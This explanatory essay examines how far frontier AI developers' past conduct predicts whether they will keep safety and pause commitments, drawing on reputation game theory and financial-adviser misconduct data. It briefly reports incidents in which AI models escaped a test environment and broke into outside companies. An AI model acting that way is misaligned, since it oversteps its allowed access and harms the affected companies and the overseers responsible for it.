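# How much an organization's past conduct should predict its behaviour in high-stakes AI development

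## What a track record is and what people want it to predict

An organization's track record is what outsiders know about how it acted in situations somewhat like the one they want to forecast. Banks look at past repayments before they lend, and hospitals ask about a surgeon's earlier operations before they hire. Governments, investors and the public now have to judge the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. Some of these companies warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe, and say they will hold a model back if it proves too dangerous. Outsiders who have to plan around such a statement must estimate how likely the company is to do what it says, and its past conduct is usually the first evidence available.

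The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Many have published a safety framework, a policy stating which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, shows a framework in use. OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, where the company's framework requires stronger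 safeguards.

The most demanding promise a company can put in a framework is a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop or delay training or release if safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic made one in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains a narrower promise. It applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that can replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures.

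Suppose a regulator wants the probability that Anthropic will in fact hold such a model back. Write C for the situation in which one of these promises requires a delay. Then:

P(delay) = P(C) × P(delay | C) + P(not C) × P(delay | not C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator thinks C has a 20% chance of arising, that Anthropic is 90% likely to keep its word if it does, and that Anthropic is 10% likely to delay when nothing obliges it to. The probability of a delay is then 0.18 + 0.08, or 26%. The regulator can therefore think a company very honest and still expect it not to delay. Anthropic also decides for itself whether C has arisen. It gave a related problem as a reason for rewriting its earlier policy: a company has a motive not to declare that it has crossed a danger threshold when crossing it triggers expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund made this sort of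 forecast without numbers. They worried less than others did about the loss of the 2023 commitment, partly because they had already thought an actual pause unlikely.

### What goes into a record

People who cite a company's record may mean its statements, its formal commitments, its routine conduct, or choices that required it to give something up. These are very different kinds of evidence.

Statements are the easiest part of a track record to produce. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Afterwards its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Also in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers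 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for US government help in building the tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. Senior executives signed too, but a request to the government does not bind a company to do anything.

Formal commitments are easier to score because their wording is fixed, but scoring them can still be difficult. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter quoted an earlier account of such promises, which said that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay if needed. The commenter conceded that this did not explicitly cover one company pausing alone, but thought it strange to read in an exception for when rivals carry on. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. The current policy also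 mixes promises with aims. In it, Anthropic states that the goals in its safety roadmap are public goals against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

Routine conduct is the ordinary work of testing, monitoring and reporting. Some of this work takes considerable computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and evaluation adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity, according to Liu's (2026) *急踩刹车* ("Slamming on the brakes") in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Routine conduct appeals to forecasters because it supplies many observations, but most of them come from ordinary weeks.

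Choices that require a company to give something up are rarer. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected partners for defensive work. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that the company still published a 244-page technical report on the model. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Days earlier it had paused training of its latest models, for the second time in three months according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Outsiders can seldom tell how much a company gives up by such a choice. When Altman announced in August that OpenAI had suspended part of its training, he said the company still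 expected to release new models soon and that the suspension would affect later ones.

### What people want to forecast

The forecasts vary as much as the evidence does. The narrowest is whether a company will keep a written promise. The forecaster has to decide which version of the promise counts, because the company can revise it before having to keep it. Someone who asked in 2024 whether Anthropic would keep its pause commitment needed to estimate how likely the company was to rewrite the commitment, as well as how likely it was to break it.

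People also want a track record to predict whether a company will disclose bad news. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, describe how Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement in July and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months before. Nobody had noticed the break-ins at the time, and a company cannot disclose what it has not detected. Outsiders can count the incidents a company disclosed, but they do not know how many it kept to itself, so they cannot work out what share it disclosed.

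People worried about catastrophe most want to predict whether a company would give up a lead over its rivals. A late report embarrasses a company and a release postponed by a few weeks loses it some sales, but a company that gives up its lead may never regain it. A company could therefore publish its reports on time and be frank about its accidents for years without anyone learning whether it would give up a lead.

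### Hidden type, hidden action and the weight of an act

Economists and political scientists use the term "hidden type" for a lasting trait that others cannot observe directly. A homeowner hiring a roofer, for example, cannot see whether the roofer cares about doing the job well even when nobody would find out. For an AI company, the hidden type that matters here is whether it is really committed to safety.

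Using a track record to predict behaviour assumes that the traits behind it last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It notes that the standard formal models treat a state's type as fixed, although in reality it can change because new people take over or the same people come to want something else. Companies change too. Anthropic began in 2021 with seven people who had left OpenAI, and it now has more than 5,000 employees. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former staff say the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

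Hidden action is a different problem. Once the tiles are on, the homeowner cannot see whether the roofer laid the waterproof sheet underneath, and may find out only in the first storm. A developer that skimps on testing before a release is also taking a hidden action. A track record is mainly useful for guessing at type, while someone can sometimes check for a hidden action directly.

How far one piece of conduct should move the homeowner's opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the act is from a committed party than from an opportunistic one. If 95% of careful roofers arrive on time for the first visit, and so do 90% of careless ones, the ratio is about 1.06. If 60% of careful roofers would come back unpaid to fix a leak two years later, against 5% of careless ones, the ratio is 12. The homeowner's new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio. A homeowner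 who starts at even odds that the roofer is careful moves to about 51% after the punctual visit and to about 92% after the free repair.

Much of the dispute over AI companies' records is about this ratio. Anthropic called for a pause in 2026, days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* includes the suspicion that such announcements are business strategy. The sceptics' argument doesn't require showing that Anthropic was insincere, only that an insincere company would have said the same thing at the same moment. OpenAI's summer pause met a similar response. Liu reports that some online commenters wondered whether "paused for safety" might become the standard explanation for a training run that was going badly, since the two look alike from outside.

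An act with a high ratio is usually a costly signal, one that an opportunist would find too expensive to imitate. A roofer who puts money in escrow against leaks for ten years has sent one, because a careless roofer would expect to lose the money. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term a little differently, for statements or actions whose sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down. It distinguishes four mechanisms:

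- tying hands, where the sender makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test models;
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start, for instance by building test facilities;
- installment costs, which fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can recover over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

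A published safety framework is a costly signal in CSET's sense to the extent that breaking it would hurt the company. Under the stricter definition, it is a costly signal only if a company that didn't intend to keep the promise would have been deterred from making it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this "fakeability", meaning how difficult it is to send the signal successfully without doing what it stands for.

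### Why the case ahead differs from the past ones

Predicting an organization's behaviour from its track record assumes that the new situation somewhat resembles the old ones. For frontier AI, the resemblance is weak in several respects.

The gains are larger in high-stakes AI development. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November 2026 and has since fallen closer to $1 trillion, though the company has not yet built the systems it warns about. Patell and Guest use the term "power shift problem" for the general difficulty that a state's conduct while others constrain it may be poor evidence of what it would do with far more power. If AI brings enormous economic growth, penalties that look severe today may seem trivial. An aggressive state would also have reason to behave well until it had that power. Patell and Guest are writing about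 governments, but their reasoning also applies to a company to the extent that powerful AI would free it from the customers, investors and regulators who restrain it now.

Rivals are close behind. The prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline is that every company would prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Commercial pressure makes the dilemma worse. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion in revenue for the same quarter. Liu ends the article by asking whether a company in that position would really delay training and release because of risks nobody has fully measured.

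Secrecy is also likely to matter more. A company may use its most capable models internally for months before the public hears of them, and Anthropic redacts the risk reports it publishes. In July 2026 it reduced internal access to the full version from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

Some harm can't be undone. Anthropic's own listing prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Roofers stay honest in large part because a homeowner whose roof leaks will hire someone else next time and tell the neighbours. The fear of losing a reputation works only if there is a next time, and a catastrophe might not leave one.

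### Three answers

People who have thought about all this still disagree about what a record is worth, and they fall roughly into three camps.

Some people hold that an organization's habits and values persist, so its record is the best available guide to its future conduct. They give most weight to what it did when doing right required a sacrifice. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued along these lines and said he was "proud of our track record". People who distrust a company also reason this way. Some stopped trusting Anthropic after it dropped its pause commitment, and Anthropic's own founders left OpenAI mainly because they had concluded that its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology.

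A second camp replies that incentives matter most. Training at the frontier takes sums that only large technology companies and major investors can supply, and these funders expect a return. A company willing to shelve a multi-billion-dollar model for safety's sake would, it argues, lose its funding to one that was not, so whoever remains at the frontier will behave like a profit-maximizer, whatever its founders believe. On this view, the good deeds on record are the ones that did not put the company's funding at risk. People in this camp expect little from a change of leadership or a better-worded policy, because the pressure would be the same. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance there will be a slowdown", partly because Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, would never agree to one.

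The third camp would count only what someone else can check. It calls for independent verification of a company's claims by a party that the company does not select, pay or control, except under strict limits. Freedman and Hadfield point out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft may fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials. They support a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would license outside organizations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Their main complaint is that the public has no independent way to tell excellent safety practices from mediocre ones, rather than that AI companies have behaved badly. They credit OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing the July incidents, but add that nothing guarantees the public will hear about the next one.

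## What economic models of reputation predict

Since the early 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of how a firm earns a reputation and when it lives up to that reputation. In these models, a firm's behaviour can depend both on its character, or "type", which is hidden from outsiders, and on what it stands to gain or lose. Most of the models concern monopolists, lenders or shops, but the same reasoning applies to a company that has promised to hold back a dangerous AI model.

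### How far a clean record should move a belief

Suppose an outsider thinks it 50% likely that a firm is committed, meaning that it will keep its safety promises whatever they cost. Otherwise the firm is opportunistic and keeps them only when that pays. Some tests of its conduct are cheap to pass, such as publishing a report on time. A committed firm always passes them, and an opportunistic one passes 95% of the time. Each pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, and after ten passes in a row the odds that the firm is committed are

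(0.5 / 0.5) × (1 / 0.95)^10 ≈ 1.67

or a probability of about 63%. Other tests are costly, such as delaying a profitable product. If an opportunist passes those only half the time, each pass doubles the odds. Three passes bring them to 8 to 1, or about 89%. The firm would need 41 cheap passes to get as far.

Even 63% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that an opportunist has an independent 5% chance of failing each test. If the same diligent office writes all ten reports, an opportunist that passes the first test will almost certainly pass the other nine. Ten passes are then only slightly stronger evidence than a single pass, which would move the belief to 51%.

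The outsider uses the belief to predict whether the firm will pass the next test. That test might be another easy one, or a severe one that a committed firm would pass and an opportunist would pass only 5% of the time.

| Record so far | Belief that the firm is committed | Chance it passes another cheap test | Chance it passes the severe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% | 53% |
| Ten cheap passes | 63% | 98% | 64% |
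| Three costly passes | 89% | 99% | 89% |

An outsider can be nearly sure that an organization will file its next report on time, even without knowing its record. Ten punctual reports therefore do little to improve a forecast of its high-stakes conduct, which improves a great deal after three occasions when the organization behaved well at a real sacrifice.

If an opportunist would also have passed every test, because passing was in its interest, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the belief stays at 50% no matter how many tests the firm passes. Interpreting a record therefore requires some view of what an opportunist would have done in the firm's place.

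### When a self-interested firm keeps its word

Consider a firm that cares only about its own gain. It has made a promise, and breaking it would bring a one-off gain of G. Its reputation is worth r a year, which it would lose from next year on if the public saw it break its word. The firm values a dollar next year at d dollars today, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Keeping its word is then worth rd next year, rd² the year after, and so on. These terms add up to r·d/(1 − d), so the firm keeps its word if

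G ≤ r · d / (1 − d)

If a good reputation is worth 10 a year to a firm (r = 10), and the firm values each year's benefit at 0.9 times the previous year's (d = 0.9), it will keep its word unless it could gain more than 90 by breaking it. If only two further years count, because the firm expects to close or to stop needing anyone's good opinion, that limit falls to 10 × (0.9 + 0.81), or 17.1. A firm that could gain 50 by breaking its word would therefore do so only in the second case, while a gain of 100 would be enough in both. The firm has no scruples throughout, so its behaviour changes without any change in its character. Its record of keeping dozens of smaller promises would not have warned an observer that it would break this one.

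Horizons can shorten for ordinary reasons, as when a trader is about to leave eBay or a chief executive is a year from retirement. A change of ownership can alter both r and G at once, as may have happened when the credit-rating agency Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000. The gain from breaking a promise can also grow after a firm has made it. An AI developer can promise a pause when pausing would mean giving up little, then have to keep the promise when it would mean giving up many times more.

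The limit is lower if the business might end for some unrelated reason. If there is a 10% chance of this each year, the firm in effect discounts at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the limit drops from 90 to about 43. Hidden action also lowers the limit. If the public would notice a breach only 30% of the time, the firm multiplies the expected loss by 0.3, and the limit drops from 90 to 27.

### How a little doubt creates a reputation

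The inequality depends on the assumption that the public will treat a firm according to its past conduct. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that this assumption is hard to justify. In his model, a chain store has a branch in each of N towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the store earns a and the rival earns 0. If the rival enters, the store can share the market, earning 0 while the rival earns b, or start a price war, earning −1 while the rival earns b − 1. Here a is above 1 and b is between 0 and 1.

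When a chain store faces a potential rival in each of a series of towns, one after another, it will share the market in the last town because there are no later rivals to scare off. A fight in the next-to-last town cannot change what happens in the last, so the store will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The model therefore predicts that every rival enters and the store never fights, although one would expect it to fight the first few to scare off the rest. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course that this is a strange prediction to hold on to once the store has fought 100 rivals in a row.

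Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by assuming that the rivals see a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs above. If the store ever shares, the rivals learn that it is weak, and every later rival will enter.

Suppose the rivals start with a belief of 1/10 that the store is strong, and let b be 1/2. In equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone) a rival stays out if its belief is above b^n, where n is the number of towns left, counting its own. The game then goes like this:

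- With five or more towns left, even a weak store would fight any rival for certain. The rivals know it and stay out. Nobody learns anything, and the belief stays at 1/10.
- With four left, a weak store might give in, but 1/10 is still above the threshold of 1/16, so the rival stays out.
- With three left, the threshold is 1/8 and the rival enters. A weak store fights with probability 1/3 and otherwise gives in. If it fights, the belief rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3), which is 1/4.
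- With two left, the rival is indifferent and may or may not enter. If it does, a weak store again fights with probability 1/3, and a fight raises the belief to 1/2.
- In the last town a weak store shares for certain.

With the same b, even an initial one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is strong keeps every rival out as long as more than ten towns remain.

"Fighting" here can stand for any conduct that hurts an organization now but benefits it later by shaping what others expect, including keeping a burdensome safety promise. A weak store would behave exactly like a strong one for almost the whole game, so anyone relying on its record would learn nothing about its type until the last few rounds. Most rivals never challenge the store, so it may have a fearsome reputation without ever having fought, much as a company may have a pause commitment that no model has yet triggered.

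Kreps and Wilson find that a weak store that discounts the future gives in to the first challenge if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1). This is the keep-your-word inequality with G = 1 (the cost of a fight) and r = a (what the store earns from each rival that stays away).

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches similar results with a different kind of doubt. The store definitely loses money by fighting, but its rivals see a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting, and another that it always shares the market. Milgrom and Roberts write that without any such doubt, past behaviour is "utterly irrelevant" to forecasting. With it, a store that always fights will face few challenges. Suppose every rival could earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as it would from entering unopposed. If the chance of the always-fight rule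 is about one in a thousand, at most four rivals will ever challenge the store. If the chance is one in a billion, at most 14 will. A reputation is worth more, and a firm will spend more to build one, when there are more occasions left to use it and when the firm gives more weight to future profits. Milgrom and Roberts expect this to hold well beyond chain stores.

The paper also examines a version with no last town and no doubt about the store's type. If an inequality equivalent to the one above holds, there is an equilibrium in which fear of losing its reputation makes the store fight every rival. But there is another in which the store never fights and every rival enters regardless of history, and there are infinitely many others. So when the inequality holds, reputation could restrain a firm, but whether it does depends on how the public responds. If people don't react to broken promises,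 r is zero and reputation gives the firm no reason to keep them.

Models that rely on doubt about a player's type also have a weakness, which Kreps and Wilson admit. They suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough. Fudenberg and Maskin proved something close to this in 1986. For a wide range of outcomes, a theorist can invent a "committed" type whose slight possibility leads ordinary self-interested players to produce that outcome. A forecaster who uses these models therefore has to specify what the public suspects the firm might be, which cannot be derived from game theory.

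### What a patient firm can guarantee itself

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, got around the problem by looking for a minimum payoff that the firm could be sure of earning, rather than working out exactly how everyone would behave. In their model, one long-lived player meets an endless series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen everything that happened before. The Stackelberg strategy is the action the long-lived player would most like to commit to publicly. For a shop, that might be always selling good products. Fudenberg and Levine proved that if the opponents give any positive probability to a type that always plays this way, a patient enough player earns almost as much as if it could commit. This is true in every equilibrium, whatever other types the opponents consider possible.

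Wolitzky gives a short proof that uses the same arithmetic as the ten tests. Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that the shop always supplies good products, and they buy whenever they think a good product is at least 50% likely. If the shop does supply good products every time, the belief at least doubles each time a customer thought a good product was less than 50% likely. A belief of 1% can double only six times, to 64%, because a seventh doubling would take it past 100%. So at most six customers will ever refuse to buy, however long the shop is in business, and a shop that cares enough about the future can accept that many refusals.

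The theorem limits how little the player can earn but leaves its conduct fairly open. In equilibrium, the shop must earn at least as much as it could by always being honest, but it may do so by being honest most of the time and cheating occasionally. Small changes in other players' payoffs can also change conduct in unexpected ways. Li and Pei (2021) find that in the chain-store game, a small subsidy to rivals for entering makes the incumbent fight harder, while a large subsidy removes its reason to fight. Someone who had seen only the effect of the small subsidy would have predicted the wrong response to the large one.

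A shop's track record of selling good products leads customers to expect good products in the future, but it does not necessarily convince them that the shop is the committed type, because an opportunist with the same incentives might have sold good products too. The distinction makes no difference to customers while the shop's incentives don't change, but it starts to matter when someone offers the shop a great deal of money to sell one bad batch.

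### Trust built on small matters

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a party deciding whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and who can show reliability only by acting reliably. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Friends do this because they want to help, but enemies may do it too, because being trusted gives them better opportunities later. The paper describes when it is in an enemy's interest to "cash in" by exploiting that trust.

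The inequality shows how this can happen when the stakes vary. Suppose a false adviser's reputation is worth 90, as in the example above, and on 50 occasions it could gain between 1 and 40 by lying. It gives honest advice all 50 times, as a true friend would, so the client learns nothing about which of the two it is dealing with. If a lie is then worth 200, the false adviser lies, while a true friend would still be honest. The good record may even have created the opportunity, because people bring their most important business to advisers they have come to trust.

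A record can still be informative under Sobel's argument. If the adviser had once turned down a gain of 150 when its reputation was worth only 90, it would have done something an opportunist would not. A single refusal of that kind would be better evidence than all 50 pieces of honest advice. An outsider judging a company should therefore look for the largest gain it has turned down and compare that with what its reputation was worth at the time. Both figures are difficult to estimate. A company that gives up a profitable release may be protecting future sales worth more than the release, in which case an opportunist would have done the same.

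Promises add a complication because a firm chooses what to promise. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, model a player who builds a reputation for doing what it announces, whatever the action. The player privately learns its payoffs for each period before making its announcement. A firm like this can keep an excellent record by announcing only what it already expects to want to do. Its record is then a good guide to whether it will do what it has just announced, but a much poorer guide to whether it will make a demanding promise next time, or withdraw one before it has to be kept.

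### Why reputations wear out

In practice, outsiders see only signs of what a firm did, whereas the models so far have mostly assumed that they see the conduct itself. A company may have avoided an accident by luck after skimping on testing, or had one despite testing carefully. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), in which Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem, shows that a patient player can still secure roughly the Stackelberg payoff if the signs are good enough for outsiders to identify its conduct statistically over time.

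Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson then proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) that the reputation itself cannot last. They illustrate this with a two-by-two game that can be interpreted in terms of safety. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff and the second is the public's.

| | Public trusts the firm | Public withholds trust |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests carefully | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
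| Firm skimps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Skimping earns the firm one unit more whatever the public does. If the firm and the public play only once, the firm skimps, the public expects it to, and both get 1. The firm would be better off if it could commit itself to careful testing, because the public would then trust it and the firm would earn 2.

The public cannot watch the tests and sees only whether the year passes without an accident. Suppose this happens 90% of the time after careful testing and 60% of the time after skimping. If everyone knows that the firm is self-interested, even a very patient firm can average at most about 1.67, because the public sometimes has to withdraw its trust after an accident that was just bad luck. If the public instead sees a small chance that the firm is the committed type, which always tests carefully, the 1992 result applies, and a patient enough firm can expect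 an average close to 2.

The gain is temporary. Cripps and colleagues show that if the firm is really self-interested, the public will almost surely discover this in the end. Their reasoning is easiest to follow when the public's behaviour depends only on its current belief about the firm:

1. Suppose the public were certain that even a self-interested firm would test carefully this year.
2. An accident would then carry no information about the firm's type, so the public would treat the firm the same way next year whether or not there had been one.
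3. But then the firm would lose nothing by skimping, and it would skimp.
4. So the public cannot be certain. A self-interested firm must skimp at least some of the time, which gives it a slightly higher accident rate than a committed one, and over enough years that rate gives it away.

A good reputation can tempt a self-interested firm to skimp on safety, because a single lapse would do the reputation little damage. In one example, the public has seen a long good record, is 90% sure that the firm is committed to safety, and thinks that a self-interested firm would skimp only 5% of the time. The probability of an accident is then 10% for a committed firm and 11.5% for a self-interested one. These probabilities are so close that an accident lowers the public's belief only from 90% to about 89%. The firm can see this, and can see that the same will be true next year.

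The theorem does not specify how long discovery takes. If the firm in this example kept skimping 5% of the time, and the public kept expecting that of a self-interested firm, the belief would take about 3,700 years on average to fall from 90% to 10%. If a self-interested firm skimped every year and the public knew that it would, 14 years would be enough. The result therefore gives little reason to expect that an occasional cheat will be exposed soon, but it does undercut the idea that a long and almost spotless record shows that a firm has stopped cheating.

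A reputation can last in two cases. The first is when the conduct would be in the firm's interest even with no reputation at stake, because then the firm has no temptation to lapse. The second is when the public sees everything, because the first lapse would expose the firm, and fear of exposure keeps it honest. Kreps and Wilson made the related point that a reputation's power seems to go together with its fragility. If the public forgives a company for every small lapse, the company has less reason to avoid the next one.

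The two theorems about earning and losing a reputation are compatible because they describe different stretches of time. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten years account for about 65% of the firm's total earnings, as valued at the start. The firm can do very well in that period and lose its reputation much later. Cripps and colleagues argue that the long run still matters, because an observer often does not know how old a relationship is and someone has to deal with the firm in its later years.

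### What new owners and leaders do to an old record

Many reputations have lasted a long time. Cripps and colleagues suggest that this is because something keeps renewing the public's uncertainty. They point to several models in which the long-lived player's type changes at random, including Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001) and Phelan's *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (2006). In Phelan's model, governments betray the public erratically, and the public regains its trust only gradually afterwards.

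Replacement helps because it keeps the public from ever becoming certain of the firm's type. If better managers might have arrived last year, good conduct this year is informative even at a firm with a poor history, so the firm always has a reason to behave well. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) generalizes this with a model in which there is a small, constant chance each period that the firm's type is redrawn at random. A patient firm can then secure nearly its Stackelberg payoff from any point in the game onwards, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed it only from the start. According to Wolitzky, the guarantee weakens only with the logarithm of the chance of replacement, so even rare changes are enough.

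Replacement gives a firm more reason to behave well today, but it also makes older evidence about the firm less informative. In the earlier example, a firm passed three costly tests and left the outsider 89% sure of its commitment. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that new people take over without outsiders noticing, and that half of all possible successors are committed. With no further evidence, the outsider's belief falls to 85% after one year, 73% after five and 64% after ten. Likewise, an outsider who was certain five years ago that a firm was opportunistic should now think it about 20% likely that the firm is committed.

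When outsiders can see the change, they don't have to assume an average rate of decay. If a founder leaves and the firm's commitment was the founder's own, their belief should go back to 50% at once. If the commitment depended on the staff or the rules, most of it may survive.

A reputation can also belong to the firm's name. Kreps (1990) models a firm whose owners each stay in business for one period. Each owner buys the name for a price p and later sells it to the next owner, who will pay only if nobody has ever abused customers under that name. An honest owner earns 1 plus the resale price, while one who cheats earns 2 and has nothing to sell, so owners stay honest as long as p is above 1. Shareholders in a listed company are in a similar position, since they can profit from its good name when they sell their shares. This incentive works only if there is a next buyer who can see past abuse.

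In Mailath and Samuelson's model, where firms' names can be bought and sold, an incompetent firm may find it profitable to buy an excellent reputation and run it down, while a competent firm is more likely to buy an average reputation and improve it. A forecaster who sees new owners take over a trusted name would therefore want to know why they paid for it.

Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which customers can look back only a limited number of periods. Their trust grows with the time since the last abuse they can see. The firm exploits them when its whole visible record is clean and trust is highest, then rebuilds its reputation and does it again. Customers who simply trusted the cleanest record would therefore choose the firm just when it was about to exploit them.

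### Where AI developers fit the models badly

All of these results depend on assumptions, and several of them are shaky for companies at the frontier of AI.

The chain store faces the same situation in every town, so its conduct in one is at least relevant to the next. An AI developer may have to decide only once whether to hold back a system that would put it far ahead of its rivals. If that system would also free the company from outside restraint, as the power shift problem suggests, the company is in the position of the store in the final town, where a weak type is certain to give in.

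A catastrophe or a bankruptcy would also end the game. Standard theorems assume that a patient player can give future payoffs as much weight as it likes, but *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that this fails when play can stop permanently. The chance of that happening may depend on what other people do. Even a patient firm may then discount the future heavily, because it might not survive long enough to be rewarded for good conduct. AI companies that depend on continual fundraising have some reason to think this way.

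The models also require people who notice a breach and can withhold something the firm wants, because they are the source of r in the inequality. Customers reliably punish a product that fails them, but when a company skips a safety test and no visible harm follows, they lose nothing and may never hear about it. Competition makes it easier for customers to leave, but it also reduces the profits a company would lose if they did. A company with losses as large as OpenAI's is mainly protecting its future income and investors' willingness to fund it until that income arrives. Investors would punish a broken safety promise if they expected it to hurt the business, but they might reward one that brought a decisive lead.

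Governments can punish more severely than the shop's customers, but they also have to consider how the company will respond to being trusted. Each customer in Levine and Fudenberg's model plays once and only needs to know what the shop will do today, while a government plays for a long time. Wolitzky explains that the theorem can fail with a long-lived opponent, who may suspect that the player will behave well until it has won the opponent's trust and then turn on the opponent. Good behaviour before that point is consistent with the suspicion, so no amount of it will remove the suspicion. A regulator deciding whether to give an AI company more freedom faces the same problem. Noisy observation can help, since unlucky signals will sometimes lead the regulator to treat the company differently and reveal how the company reacts.

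Rival developers are also long-lived, and each may be trying to build a reputation with the others. Economists understand this case least. Wolitzky cites a 1997 theorem by Cripps and Thomas about two equally patient players who both gain if they coordinate on one action and get nothing otherwise. Even if each has a small chance of being committed to that action, there are equilibria in which both get almost nothing. Each player waits for the other to become convinced, and convincing someone who is also waiting takes too long to be worthwhile. No theorem guarantees that a company can start a mutual slowdown by showing restraint first, but none rules it out either.

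Finally, the models treat a firm as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. Milgrom and Roberts doubted this assumption, noting that a firm contains many people with their own aims and information, and that there is no compelling reason for a group's choices to resemble those of one person. In an AI company, the staff who run safety tests may settle most routine questions, while the chief executive, the board and the largest investors settle the few that involve billions of dollars. Hundreds of careful routine decisions would then be good evidence about the safety staff but much weaker evidence about the people who will decide whether to give up a lead.

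## How well past conduct predicts later conduct when conditions stay the same

In models of reputation, a good record can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on what an opportunist would have done in the same position. Data on people or firms that repeatedly face much the same choice can narrow this range. In several such settings, past misconduct strongly predicts further misconduct, but a clean record is less informative than one might expect.

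### Financial advisers

The largest study of this kind, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016), collected the public disciplinary records of about 1.2 million people who were registered as US financial advisers at some point between 2005 and 2015. It counted only the more serious entries as misconduct, such as criminal convictions, regulators' final rulings and customer complaints that ended in a payment. In an average year, 0.6% of advisers received a new misconduct entry. Among those who had just received one, 11% received another the next year. The figure was still about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth.

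Some of that 11% may be double counting, because a single offence can produce entries in two calendar years, but that can hardly explain why the rate was still more than twice the average nine years later. Bad luck can't explain the number of repeat offenders either. Of the registered advisers with a misconduct record, 27% had two or more entries, whereas Egan and colleagues calculate that about 2% would if misconduct were random. About 1% of doctors face a malpractice case each year, which is similar to the rate for advisers, but more than half of doctors eventually face one. A malpractice case is therefore weaker evidence about a doctor than a misconduct entry is about an adviser.

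Egan and colleagues also compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with a record of misconduct were 2.4 percentage points more likely to offend in a given year, which made their risk about five times the average. Differences between firms or local markets cannot explain this gap.

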